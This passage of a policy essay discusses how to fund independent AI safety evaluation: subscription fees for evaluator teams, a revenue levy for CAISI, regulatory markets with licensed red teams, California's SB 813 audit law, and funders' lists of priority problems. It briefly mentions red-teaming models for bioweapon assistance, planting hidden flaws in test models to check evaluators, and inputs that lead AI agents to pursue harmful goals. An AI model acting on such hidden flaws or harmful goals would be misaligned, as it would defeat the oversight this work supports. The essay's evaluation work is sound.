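A buyer also could not rely on the promise under the current system. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that the administration has not published its framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers. A company could buy a voucher and still have its model blocked by export controls. The Center for American Progress also warns that a president could hold back one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Without a law that set out the rules and let companies appeal to a court, vouchers would give officials another way to favour particular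 companies.

### Paying for evaluation teams

An evaluation team resembles a reserve antibiotic because much of its value comes from being ready. A government may need experts within days when a developer finishes an unusually capable model, but it cannot hire and train them that quickly. Suppose a good team costs $30 million a year and charges $1.5 million per evaluation. In a year with ten evaluations, it would earn half its costs and might have to lay off people it would want the following year. A flat annual fee of $30 million would keep the team together and remove its reason to please developers in the hope of more work.

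The closest existing proposal comes from Anthropic. *SB 813* (2026), a bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, reports that Anthropic wants the law to require independent evaluation of advanced models. Anthropic suggests government funding or a shared pool, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. The evaluators would see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish their own assessment. Others should write the detailed rules because Anthropic would be one of the companies evaluated, but shared funding does address a real conflict of interest.

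In the United States, developers can voluntarily submit their models to a government evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small to assess models reliably. A 0.1% levy on developers' revenue would raise $100 million for every $100 billion they earned, nearly seven times that budget. Since every large developer would pay, none could leave the cost to its competitors.

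Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Hadfield propose a different way to create a buyer, which they first described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In a regulatory market, the government decides what regulation must achieve and licenses private organisations to work out how. Developers have to hire one of these private regulators, which compete on cost and convenience and lose their licences if they do not achieve the government's goals.

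One of their examples is the risk that AI will help terrorists make biological weapons. The government would announce a date by which developers must hire a licensed "red team", a group that tries to make a model behave dangerously. A panel of experts would license teams whose methods gave high confidence that a model could not help make these weapons, even under sophisticated attack. The panel would set more specific requirements as it learned what worked. Because every developer would need a licensed team, investors would have a reason to pay for better testing methods.

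The proposal works only if the government can recognise poor regulators. For self-driving cars, it could count accidents. For biological weapons, years without an attack would show very little, and a lenient regulator might win customers by being cheap and quick. The government could instead send each red team, without warning, a model with a planted flaw and see whether the team found it. The same checks would work for evaluators on a subscription.

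The small number of developers is also a problem for a regulatory market. Hadfield and Clark accept that such a market must be large enough to support several regulators. If three developers shared two regulators, one regulator would have only one customer and could hardly risk offending it. A subscription from a common fund would be safer for the most advanced models, while a regulatory market may suit the many more companies that use AI in hiring, banking or transport.

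Recent laws are only a partial remedy. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives the text of a California law, signed in September 2026, under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess AI risks. Developers may pay these organisations, but the payment cannot depend on the result. The law does not require developers to hire one, but it lets courts consider an audit as evidence in a lawsuit, which gives developers some reason to buy one. The state has until January 2028 to decide which organisations qualify. The AI Futures Project forecasts that AI may be able to replace the best human AI researchers by then. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a law creating a register of AI auditors.

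Other states have taken similar steps. Fathom (2026), which sponsored the California bill, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of the idea and that Connecticut's legislature has passed a voluntary pilot. Illinois's legislature went further and passed a bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay for an outside audit every year. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a range of options from self-governance to government mandates with penalties. On that scale, California is still close to self-governance, while the Illinois bill would create actual demand for audits.

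The promise also needs laws or long contracts to make it credible. In October 2023 a US executive order required a government agency to write guidelines for red-teaming AI models. The next president rescinded it in January 2025. A team that had hired staff because of that order would have lost its main support after 15 months. A government could reduce this risk by setting aside several years of evaluators' fees, as the World Bank did with the money for the pneumococcal AMC.

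### Lists of priority problems

Publishing a list of priority problems costs little and can be done immediately. Coefficient Giving and Schmidt Sciences have both published lists of the research they want. Coefficient Giving's list includes example projects, such as looking for ordinary inputs that lead AI agents to pursue harmful goals. Because both organisations also award grants, their lists probably influence researchers more than a list without money would.

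AI safety has no equivalent of WHO to produce a shared list of research priorities. Because Coefficient Giving provides so much of the outside funding, a mistake in its priorities could affect much of the field. Several funders could reduce this risk by surveying a wide group of experts, as WHO did for bacteria, and publishing how much the ranking depends on who answers. They could add a criterion that WHO did not need, the chance that solving a problem would also make AI more capable.

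A list of priority problems usually does not define what counts as a solution, so funders cannot use it to decide who earns a reward. They can use it to see where a good test is missing. For example, if many experts ranked hidden flaws near the top, a funder could first pay for the 200 test models and offer a purchase commitment only once the test had proved reliable. WHO took seven years to revise its list of bacteria, but a list for AI safety would need revising at least every year.
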